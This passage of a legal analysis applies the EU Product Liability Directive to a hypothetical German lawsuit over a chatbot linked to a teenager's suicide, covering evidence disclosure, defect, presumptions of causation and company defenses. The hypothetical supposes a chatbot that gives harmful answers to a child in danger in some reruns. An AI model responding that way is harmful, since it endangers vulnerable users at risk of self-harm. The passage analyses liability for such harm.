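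Suppose a chatbot comes out in Germany in March 2027, a teenager dies a year later, and his parents bring a claim like the Raines'. The directive covers death and medically recognized damage to psychological health, so they could also have claimed if he had survived with such an injury.

The company would probably reply first that the harm came from information. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product and gives the contents of e-books as an example. The parents would answer that they are suing over a system that, unlike an e-book, responds to a child in danger. Goldman's objection to the line between an app and its contents could therefore come up in Germany too.

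If the parents present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. A chat log and a few reruns with similar results might be enough to meet that threshold. The court has to limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it has to protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present complicated material in an understandable form. The parents could ask for safety tests, moderation scores and failure rates, but it's less clear that they could demand to run the old model themselves.

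The court would consider the chatbot defective if it didn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court would take into account foreseeable uses and the needs of the intended users, so a company that markets a chatbot to teenagers would have to allow for how teenagers behave. The parents don't have to produce an alternative design, although a comparison with other versions would help them. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

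The parents must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive requires courts to presume the defect or the causal link in certain situations. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must presume the causal link if the parents have established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it.

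A further presumption for complex products applies if the parents show that the defect or the causal link is likely but, even after disclosure, face excessive difficulty in proving it, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. Suppose reruns produce harmful answers 6% of the time, and the company's tests had found the same problem, but no expert can explain what in the model or its training produces them. The parents have shown that a defect is likely and have a good reason for not proving more, so the court could presume the defect. German judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact before they accept it, so having to show only that it is likely would help the parents considerably.

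Causation is harder to prove, and much of the difficulty comes from the complexity of a person's life rather than the technical complexity of the chatbot. The directive's wording doesn't limit the presumption to technical difficulties, and according to its preamble, the link between a medicine and an illness can be too hard to prove. A court could extend that reasoning to a chatbot and a suicide, but it would still need evidence that the link was likely. A log full of alarming answers might not be enough if the teenager had been in danger for years.

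The company can argue that disclosure gave the parents everything they needed, so their difficulty wasn't excessive, or that their evidence doesn't make a defect likely. If the court presumes a defect, the company can try to disprove it, for example with a large set of replays in which the chatbot almost always responds safely and brings in help. If the court presumes a causal link, the company could offer medical records or messages to friends suggesting that something else led to the death. Once a presumption applies, the company has to bring such evidence itself, because pointing out gaps in the parents' case is no longer enough.

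The company may also be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although the directive lets countries restrict this defense in some circumstances. A court can reduce the damages if the injured person was partly at fault. The company can't use its terms of use to exclude liability. It also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the release if an update under its control caused the defect.

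EU countries have until December 9 to write these rules into their own law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Some countries may well be late, as France was by about ten years with the 1985 directive. Delay matters because a private claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. Until the national law is in place, courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a claimant who loses out may be able to seek compensation from the state.

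In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases outside product liability. It would still have required fault but made it easier to link fault to harm. For instance, if a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

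The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A European in Derek Mobley's or Jake Moffatt's position would therefore have to rely on other laws, and in many cases would still have to prove that a person or company was at fault.
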